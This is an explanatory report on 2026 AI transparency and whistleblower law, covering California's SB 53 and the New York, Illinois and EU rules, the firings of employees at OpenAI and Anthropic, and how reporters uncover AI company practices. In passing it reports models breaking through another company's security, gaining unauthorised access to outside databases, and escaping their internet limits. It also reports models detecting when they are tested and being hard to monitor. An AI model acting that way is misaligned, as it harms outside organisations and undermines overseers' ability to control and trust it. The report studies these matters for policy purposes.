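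OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 before Newsom signed it, but on August 21 it asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the proposal would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could break through another company's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal would also require stronger protections against models that get around internal security.

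OpenAI's request was mainly about preventing such incidents. A company could monitor its models closely and still tell the public nothing. Hugging Face's chief executive, by contrast, had asked on August 3 that AI companies be forced to disclose hacks by their agents.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to ask for more regulation. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that the extra costs could create a "moat" against smaller rivals, though he thought the protections might also be needed. A year earlier, OpenAI had itself warned Newsom that young firms, unlike large ones, often could not absorb such costs (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

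### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature first passed it, was broader than California's law. It would have made companies report events that gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of serious harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. That requirement could well have covered the Hugging Face break-in. But Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to change it. The amendments of March 2026 brought it into line with California's SB 53, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

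New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after they reasonably believe one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. A new office within New York's Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on the developers, will receive the reports and can write further rules. PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, notes that incident reports will be exempt from public records requests and that the office's anonymised yearly reports will start in 2028.

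Illinois went further by requiring audits in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Because the auditor must explain each departure from the law, the redacted copy could become the most useful public document that any of the three states requires, depending on how much the companies black out.

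The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must assess the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. Companies that sign it, including OpenAI, send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model. They publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

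The table applies one test to all four sets of rules: does the information reach the public, or only an official?

| Information | California | New York (from 2027) | Illinois (mostly from 2028) | EU Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions | Official; sometimes a public summary |
| Risk assessment of a released model | Public summary | Public summary | Public summary | Official; sometimes a public summary |
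| Risks of internal use | Official only | Official only | Official only | Official only |
| Individual incidents | Official only | Official only | Official only | Official only |
| Yearly compliance audit | None required | None required | Public, with redactions | None required |

The EU's code gives developers as little as two days to report the gravest incidents and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. These reports go to the AI Office, so European officials can learn more than citizens. Training data is an exception, because the EU makes developers publish a summary of what they used. A separate California law, AB 2013, has also required developers to post documentation about their data since January 2026.

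No column in the table shows a public disclosure requirement for internal use or individual incidents, so the public still depends on voluntary announcements, leaks and reporters to learn about both.

### Verdicts on the first year

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law contained no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

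*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report published in November for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more favourable. It describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims.

They found that in the year after the law passed, there were documented cases of models exploiting unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorised access to outside databases, risks that had previously been hypothetical. They expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They consider several basic questions still open, such as which companies the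 law should cover and how detailed a framework has to be.

The Carnegie report discloses that one of its writers has since moved to Anthropic and another to the Office of Emergency Services, and that an adviser now works at OpenAI. Readers should know that these contributors have close ties to the companies and the government. Those ties do not make the analysis wrong, and few people understand these laws without having worked near one or the other.

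The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours lighter regulation, also supports disclosure. Its comparison of the three states, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) by John Bailey, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The argument is sound, because a rule that orders a particular safety test may be obsolete within a year, whereas a duty to publish whatever tests the company ran will last longer. But a company under that duty still decides which tests to run.

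### Federal proposals

In June, the Associated Press article *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that federal legislation had stalled while states went ahead, six months after President Trump warned them not to. By early December, Congress had enacted none of the proposals below, and any bill still pending when this Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced.

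A draft of the Great American AI Act, by Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan, was circulating in June 2026. It would set national rules for frontier developers and limit states' power to make their own. The draft would require assessment by an independent third party, which the GW Regulatory Studies Center contrasts with the EU's reliance on a manufacturer's own declaration. Independent assessment would be an improvement on SB 53, but how much the public benefited would depend on whether anyone had to publish the results.

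OpenAI put forward its own blueprint on June 2. Under the plan, which it calls "reverse federalism," Congress would write the state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, into federal law and then override the states. The blueprint would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

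How much the public would learn under either plan depends on which state rules remain in force. If Congress adopted California's text and stopped the states from adding to it, individual incident reports would stay confidential across the country and Illinois could lose its published audits. If Congress adopted the Illinois version, the requirement to publish audits would apply nationwide.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stricter controls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry's use of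 regulation to serve itself. The plan is mainly about control, and although evaluators inside a company would learn a great deal, voters would learn it only if the law also gave the evaluators the right to publish.

Securities law, by contrast, makes company filings public by default. A company listed on an American exchange must describe its material risks in these filings, and shareholders can sue if it misleads them. In December 2025 an advisory committee to the Securities and Exchange Commission recommended that listed companies also explain how their boards oversee AI and how AI affects their business. The commission's chairman, Paul Atkins, preferred to rely on existing rules.

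That recommendation was about companies' use of AI in general. Extending it to safety incidents at frontier companies would have two drawbacks. First, private companies do not have to make these filings, and OpenAI and Anthropic both grew very large while private, though Anthropic was preparing a public share offering in November 2026. Second, the filings only have to cover what matters to investors, and a near-accident that costs the company nothing may not qualify. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has filed with the commission for two decades, yet Google still published safety information for Gemini 2.5 Pro late.

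### What investigators learn

Government investigators can demand documents that companies would not otherwise publish. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the commission was seeking records on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

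None of this material has to become public. Federal law generally requires the commission to keep material it obtains by subpoena confidential, and exempts that material from freedom-of-information requests. If the commission sues or announces a settlement, some of the material may become public, but only the parts that support its case. If it closes the investigation without action, the public may learn little more than that an investigation took place.

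The commission can also publish general studies. In January 2025 it released a staff report on partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, a year after ordering five firms to supply information. California's attorney general is separately investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Mission Local reported that members of Congress have also asked OpenAI for key records, with little success.

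### Objections to disclosure laws

Companies' first objection is that disclosure could expose trade secrets. The state laws address this by allowing redactions. California's law is generous to companies, since nobody in government routinely checks whether a redacted passage contains a secret. New York's original bill would have let officials inspect most redacted sections. That seems a fair compromise, because it would have protected the company from its competitors without making it the sole judge of what counts as a secret.

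The security objection is strongest against publishing technical details immediately, but it doesn't justify keeping an incident's existence secret permanently. KQED points out that California already requires companies to disclose data breaches. A similar rule for AI incidents could require the company to publish a short notice after it fixes the flaw, giving the date, the kind of harm and the developer's name.

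Critics also say that these laws produce paperwork that reveals little. Newsom himself said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", and a company can satisfy much of it with a system card it would have published anyway. Supporters reply that the disclosures become more valuable as they accumulate. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, called it "evidence-generating policy". Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* makes a libertarian case for the same approach, on the grounds that disclosure leaves room for experiment and gives lawmakers the information to write better rules later.

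This argument has some merit. A published framework is now a legal commitment, so a reporter who shows that a company broke it has found a possible legal violation as well as an embarrassment. The evidence-gathering argument is weaker for incidents, because California law did not require a report on the year's most important one.

The last objection is that companies will face different rules in every state. Levi and colleagues describe "an emerging patchwork", but *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, finds the three laws so similar that they amount to a national standard. The laws are more alike than different. All three use the same computing power and revenue thresholds and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, and a company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline will usually have met California's as well.

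The states have also prepared for a federal law. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that each state lets developers meet certain state duties by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois adds the condition that the federal standard must require outside audits at least as rigorous as its own.

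## How employees' knowledge gets out, and what holds it back

When officials must keep an incident report confidential, the public may learn what happened only if an employee of the company discloses it. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to managers, a government body or the public. AI employees have reasons not to become whistleblowers. They have signed contracts, they could lose shares they own, and their employer can investigate and dismiss them. Their legal protection is also limited, because American law mostly protects people who report violations of the law, and many of the dangers that worry AI employees are not illegal.

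### Contracts and equity

Technology companies routinely ask staff to sign non-disclosure agreements, most of which are unremarkable. A non-disparagement agreement goes further by forbidding someone to criticise a company, even with facts that are already public. A former employee who reveals no secrets can still break such an agreement by telling a newspaper that the company is careless.

Equity gives a company a way to enforce such promises. Frontier AI companies pay their staff partly in shares or similar rights, which "vest", or become the employee's own, after a set period of work. While a company is private, employees usually cannot sell even vested shares without its cooperation, so someone who leaves with very valuable shares may still depend on the company to sell them.

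Until May 2024, OpenAI used the threat of losing vested equity to keep former employees quiet. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that when Daniel Kokotajlo left that year, the company wanted him to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. He refused, even though he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity.

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit agreement, which she had seen, barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or signed and later broke it, could lose all their vested equity. The ban on mentioning the agreement probably explains why outsiders had heard so little about it. Nobody who had signed could describe the terms without risking their equity, so a reporter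 needed either the document itself or someone who had been willing to give up the money.

Sam Altman replied on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' equity or stop them from selling it. His signature does not prove that he knew, since chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely, but he was responsible for the terms either way. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel vested equity, and it released most of them from their non-disparagement promises.

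Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage for the reversal and say the law offered Kokotajlo "scant protection". They campaign for whistleblower rights, but the timing supports their account. The terms had been in place for some time, and OpenAI dropped them within about a week of the first article.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Only two signers came from DeepMind. About half of the 13 stayed anonymous, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

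The signers argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that employees are among the few people who know enough to hold them to account. Broad confidentiality agreements stopped employees from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks they feared were still legal. They asked the companies to commit to four things:

- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
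- Employees could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Current and former employees could speak publicly about risks, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last commitment is the hardest for a company to accept, since the employee would usually decide whether the other processes had failed. It is still much narrower than a general right to leak, because the signers accepted that a company may keep secrets and that an employee should normally try other routes first.

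OpenAI responded that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate. It said it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee led by directors and safety leaders. Both are internal to the company. The signers had also asked for a way to reach people outside it, which became the central issue in the dismissals of 2026.

### The disputes of 2026

OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy, in early January. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica, and had raised concerns about child safety. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firing, and The Currency carried part of its report. OpenAI told her she was fired for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with the concerns she had raised.

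Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove whether such a dismissal is retaliation. The timing looks suspicious because OpenAI fired her within weeks of her objections. But an employee who objects to a product can also mistreat a colleague, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* shows that even the chronology came partly from anonymous sources. Whichever account is true, the dismissal may affect how risky other employees think it is to object.

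Jacob Coxon resigned voluntarily from Anthropic on September 8 after four months at the company. He told Mills (2026), in the Axios report *Scoop*, that he left two months before any of his equity vested. Responding to the common suspicion that warnings about AI are a form of marketing, he said, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He still owned equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before.

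Columbia Journalism Review quoted David Sacks dismissing the warning as "just vibes", and Coxon's own account gives that view some support. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would do in future. He did say from his daily work that models detect when someone is testing them and reason about it, but companies and evaluators had already published similar findings.

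The public learned more from the responses to Coxon. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Dario Amodei wrote that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", as quoted in the personal blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Sacks could reasonably dismiss the opinion of a researcher who had spent four months at the company, but that is harder when the person in charge of the work agrees.

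Coxon wrote in his post that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Before OpenAI reversed its exit terms in 2024, a former employee could have lost their OpenAI equity for publishing that statement.

In the most contested case, OpenAI confirmed on October 1 that it had dismissed three safety staff, who it said had mishandled sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. In April 2024, OpenAI had also fired the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). Aschenbrenner later said he was fired after sharing a safety document with outside researchers.

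A week later the three gave their side in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny any misconduct, and each of them has a different story:

- Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He says the company told him, without details and only verbally, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote.
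- Mikita Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring. He says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any intellectual property, and says he removed sensitive details from documents and kept his managers informed.
- Jasmine Wang, a program manager, says the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her this access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

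OpenAI denies that it punished the three safety researchers it fired for speaking out. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In an internal memo, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", and strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

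That last statement suggests that the contact with an evaluator was at least part of the problem. Yet Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI did not link the firings to METR when it spoke to Fortune. The company has not said publicly which documents or conversations broke which rule. METR, which might know, declined to comment.

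Neither account can be confirmed without those details. A company with valuable secrets may dismiss people who are careless with them, and the three have an obvious interest in appearing innocent. But they have given specific explanations that OpenAI could contradict if they were false. They also say the company was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. If so, an employee's conversation could have broken a policy that was written only afterwards.

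They worried that OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with METR, but in November the company named METR as one of four embedded evaluators, with less access than Altman had promised. They also warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That is plausible, but they no longer work there, and in November many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic still told Axios their fears about unreleased models.

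A leak investigation can frighten people who have leaked nothing. On September 1, The Information published an article about the difficulty of monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. Three people felt they had to deny being its source, although OpenAI had not publicly accused them. Staff who see this may become more careful about legitimate conversations too, including those with evaluators the company invited.

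### One employee, several laws

Suppose an engineer trains models at a frontier company in San Francisco and does no safety work. She notices that a new model, which the company uses only internally, sometimes gets around the limits on its internet access. She thinks the model could disable a hospital's computers and endanger a dozen patients. Her managers have listened to her, but they disagree and keep using the model. As far as she knows, the company is following its own published framework and breaking no law.

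The table shows how each rule would apply to her if the company fired her for speaking. The New York and EU entries apply if she works there.

| Rule | If she tells an official | If she tells a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | Not protected, because she is not reporting a violation | Not protected |
| SB 53 | Not protected, because of her job and the size of the danger | Not protected |
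| New York's general whistleblower law | Probably protected | Not protected |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Probably protected | Not protected |
| 2026 defence bill amendment (proposed) | Probably protected, even as a contractor | Not protected |
| EU whistleblower directive | Protected if the danger involves a breach of EU law | Sometimes protected, on the same condition |

The United States has no single whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and Congress has protected private-sector workers industry by industry, usually after a scandal. The collapse of the energy company Enron led to protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the 2008 financial crisis led to more in the Dodd-Frank Act. Most state laws protect only people who report violations of the law. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception, since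 it also protects people who report dangers to public health or safety.

SB 53 was supposed to fill this gap in California. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a danger, and from using contracts to silence them. But Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics had wanted. The final text covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That leaves out most staff, including engineers who build the models and may be the first to notice a problem.

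An eligible employee must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial" danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53 itself. The first condition uses SB 53's high threshold for a catastrophe, so even a safety researcher would have to show that she reasonably feared something much worse than harm to a dozen patients.

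Calling the law's protection an "illusion" is fair for most employees but too harsh for the few it covers. If one of them shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. That rule would greatly help an employee in a dispute over motive like Beiermeister's, though her concerns about erotica would not have met the danger test. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who reported a concern.

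The second condition may also help people who are not on the safety team. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of state law to the government or to a manager with power to investigate, and a breach of the company's published safety framework counts as a violation. An engineer is therefore probably safer reporting that the company broke its framework than complaining that the framework is too weak.

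### The federal proposals

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. His office says in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill is a response to severance and non-disclosure agreements that deter current and former employees from going to the federal government, including Congress.

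Congress borrowed the test from the law for government employees, so courts have decades of practice applying it. They look at how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. Sayidali and colleagues note that judges have not required a catastrophe. The engineer would have a good case, because she can identify the model, the failure and the likely victims. Coxon's public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade describes a far greater danger, but a court might well find that it isn't "specific" enough.

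The bill could protect employees who turned out to be wrong, as long as their belief was reasonable. It would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration, where the public never hears the evidence. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest of the current proposals, but think it doesn't address every pressure on AI insiders.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has made little progress. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and WTFVote's bill tracker page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, lists no later action. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, tried a faster route. They proposed an amendment that would add nearly the same protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment would also cover contractors, who do much of the work at AI companies.

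The faster route, through the defence bill, was still slow. When Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the House and Senate bills in mid-October in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, the full House had passed its bill, but only a committee had approved the Senate's. An amendment offered to the full Senate has no effect unless senators adopt it or negotiators put it into the final text. A new version of the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8. It is unconfirmed whether this version includes the whistleblower protections, which were not yet law on that date. The Great American AI Act, which was also still a draft, has its own whistleblower provisions.

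### Telling an official and telling a journalist

None of the American rules in the table would protect the engineer if she went to a newspaper. SB 53 covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with power over the employee or the problem. Grassley's bill covers reports to managers, federal agencies and Congress. Federal trade secret law gives immunity to someone who reveals a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but it has no similar protection for someone who tells a reporter.

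Government employees have broader rights. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told an MSNBC reporter that his agency was about to take marshals off overnight flights to save money, shortly after it had warned them of a possible hijacking plot. The agency dropped the plan after the story appeared, and fired MacLean when it learned he was the source. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in his favour because no statute specifically prohibited the disclosure. The AI proposals in Congress borrow the danger test from the whistleblower law that protected him, but they don't let employees choose whom to tell.

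The European Union's whistleblower directive protects some people who go to the press. A worker is protected if she has reported a breach to the authorities and they have not acted in time, normally within three months. She is also protected if she goes straight to the public because she reasonably believes that the danger is imminent or manifest, or that going to the authorities would probably achieve nothing or expose her to retaliation. These conditions are close to what "A Right to Warn" proposed.

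The European directive covers only breaches of EU law, so its drawback is that reports of legal dangers do not qualify. This is less of a problem than it would be in America, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. If the engineer worked in Paris, she could argue that a company that ignores a model's escapes is failing in that duty. She would need some legal knowledge or a good lawyer to recognize this.

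Protecting employees who report to officials does little by itself to inform the public. California exempts whistleblower reports under SB 53 from public records requests, as it does companies' own incident reports. If the engineer were eligible and went to the attorney general, the state might force the company to act, which could be the best outcome for the patients. But voters would not find out unless the state sued or someone talked. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized, aggregated summary of whistleblower reports each year.

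None of the American laws clearly protects an employee who talks to an outside evaluator such as METR, because it is neither a government body nor part of OpenAI's management. Even if Korbak could prove that OpenAI fired him for what he told METR, he might have no claim under SB 53. In 2024 "A Right to Warn" asked for a channel through which employees could reach an independent organisation, which is still missing. Such a channel matters more now that evaluators work inside the companies and depend on candid conversations with staff.

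### Published company policies

An employee who is worried about a model will usually raise the concern inside the company first. About three-quarters of the people who received awards from the American securities regulator's whistleblower programme had first tried to address the problem internally. The share among all whistleblowers may differ, since awards go only to successful cases, but a company's own procedure clearly matters.

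In July 2025, more than 30 organisations and experts backed a campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025) named OpenAI as the only frontier company that had done so, and only after the scandal over its exit agreements. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had not. Karl Koch, who leads the campaign, also co-wrote the Tech Policy Press article on Congress with two others.

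The request is modest, because a whistleblowing policy contains no training methods, and publishing it would let people compare companies before they accept a job. The campaign also wants companies to report how well their systems work, which would be more useful. A policy can promise an anonymous hotline, but staff can't tell whether they have reason to trust it unless the company reports how many people used it, what was done in response, and how many of those people still work there.

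A published policy doesn't settle a dispute about what an employee did. OpenAI had one when it dismissed the three safety employees, but they say they still had to guess what the limits were. They have asked the company to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Requiring written reasons for a dismissal would also have helped, since Korbak says he received none.

### The case for confidentiality

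Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret, and the best is security. A reporter's laptop is easier to break into than a frontier company's servers, so an employee who knows how a model escaped its restrictions should normally tell an official first and leave the method out of any public account.

Trade secrets also matter more in this industry than in most, because researchers move easily between rivals. Coxon, for example, worked on training at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Without binding confidentiality agreements, a company that spent heavily on a new method could lose it to a rival when a researcher changed jobs. But non-disparagement agreements restrict opinions, including opinions about facts already in the newspapers, and do nothing to protect methods. OpenAI's business has survived without the lifelong version.

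Trust between colleagues is harder to weigh. OpenAI told CBS News that its safety teams see internal insights that require deep trust. If executives expect whatever they show these teams to reach a journalist, they will probably show them less, and the teams will know less about the dangers they are checking for. When a company fires safety staff without a clear explanation, employees in turn become reluctant to write things down or raise them with an evaluator. Korbak and colleagues make this second argument, but both arguments assume that safety work depends on frank private conversations.

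Leaks can also be selective or wrong. An employee sees only one part of a company, may misunderstand the rest, and may have a grudge or own shares in a competitor. Even an accurate leak can do harm. Korbak and colleagues say that the article in The Information undermined their efforts to get several companies to agree to limits on AI designs that humans cannot monitor. Outsiders can't easily assess this claim, but they had no obvious reason to invent it, since they want the public to know that models are becoming harder to monitor.

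A journalist can reduce these risks by asking the company for its side, looking for a second source and leaving out dangerous details. These checks are imperfect, but an anonymous social media post goes through none of them. A law would meet most of the companies' legitimate objections if it protected only employees who withheld technical secrets and went to the press after officials had failed to act. Such a law would still have to define when officials have failed. Europe's three-month limit is clear, but a company can train a new model and deploy it internally in less time.

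## How reporters find out what companies do not say

When an employee tells a reporter about a dangerous model, the reporter has to find out how she knows and then look for a document or another witness before reporting her claim. Reporters also learn about AI companies without an insider's help, from court files, government records, tests of products and files that companies expose by mistake.

### What each method can establish

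| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential sources | What employees saw, and what they believe | Readers cannot judge the source's motives or position |
| Internal documents | What the company decided or allowed | Practice may differ from the written rule |
| Court filings | What people wrote at the time or swore to later | Each side picks the extracts that help its case |
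| Public-records requests | What a company told officials | The laws don't cover private companies |
| Tests of products | What a model did in particular conversations | A few tests do not show how often it happens, or why |
| Accidental exposure | Plans and products the company has not announced | Drafts may be out of date, and nobody can plan for a mistake |

Public-records laws apply to government bodies, so a reporter cannot use them to demand OpenAI's test results. They are more useful for lobbying, because officials are one party to the correspondence. McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, that Google was helping to write state laws while pushing for loopholes. A company's emails to a state agency about such a law are often public records, though many legislatures exempt their own files.

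Accidental leaks can reveal information that no official has. In March 2026, Fortune found a draft announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model among files that the company had left publicly accessible. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model and blamed the leak on human error. The public learned of Mythos earlier than the company had planned, but mostly through the company's own promotional language.

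### Checking an anonymous insider

Suppose an engineer tells a newspaper that her company's model got around its internet limits. The reporter first confirms that she works at the company, in a job where she could know this. He then asks how she knows. If she read the activity logs herself, she is a witness, but if a colleague told her, the reporter needs to talk to the colleague.

A reporter checks a source's account against evidence that does not depend on her word, such as a dated message or an internal report. A second source helps only if that person learned of the event separately. Two engineers who heard about it at the same meeting can confirm what someone said there, but both will be wrong about the event if the speaker was wrong. The reporter also asks what the original source might gain from the story.

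Finally, the reporter sends the company the specific claims and gives it time to answer. A detailed denial may reveal a mistake in the story. A general statement that the company takes safety seriously is of little use, because companies say this about true and false stories alike. Many newspapers also require an editor to know the source's name before publication.

Readers see only the published article, but its wording gives some clues about how reliable the sourcing is. "An employee who took part in the tests" is a stronger description than "a person familiar with the matter", which may mean an investor or a friend. Claims that include dates, numbers and names of systems are also more credible than claims about mood, because the company could easily disprove them if they were false.

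### Reuters and Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters had a copy of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages and set out what behaviour staff and contractors should accept when building and training the company's AI products. According to the Reuters story, which Dawn reprinted as *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), the rules allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They also let Meta's assistant write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and produce false stories about real people if it added a disclaimer.

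The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's bots flirted with teenagers, and Fast Company had reported that some sexually suggestive bots resembled children. Meta could have called that behaviour a fault in the product. The document was stronger evidence because it showed that Meta's written rules permitted such conversations. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

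Reuters sent Meta questions in early August. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said that, after receiving the questions, it had removed the passages allowing romantic role-play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and admitted that the company had enforced those policies inconsistently. The document contained several such examples, so a single slip is unlikely to explain them. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters asked about, and it declined to share the new version.

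Reuters published its story on August 14. The next day Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to preserve all relevant records. His letter, *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (Hawley, 2025), complained that the company had "made retractions only after this alarming content came to light". The same morning, his office announced an investigation by the Senate subcommittee he chaired (*‘Kids Deserve Protection’*, Senator Hawley's office, 2025).

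Other senators soon joined in. *Senators press Meta on AI chatbots* (Chalfant, 2025) reported that a group from both parties had written to the company. Their letter, published by Senator Schatz's office (2025), cites another Horwitz story from August 14, about a retired man who never came home after a Meta chatbot invited him to meet. In a separate letter, Senator Ed Markey relied on the Reuters report to urge Meta "again" to keep minors away from its chatbots.

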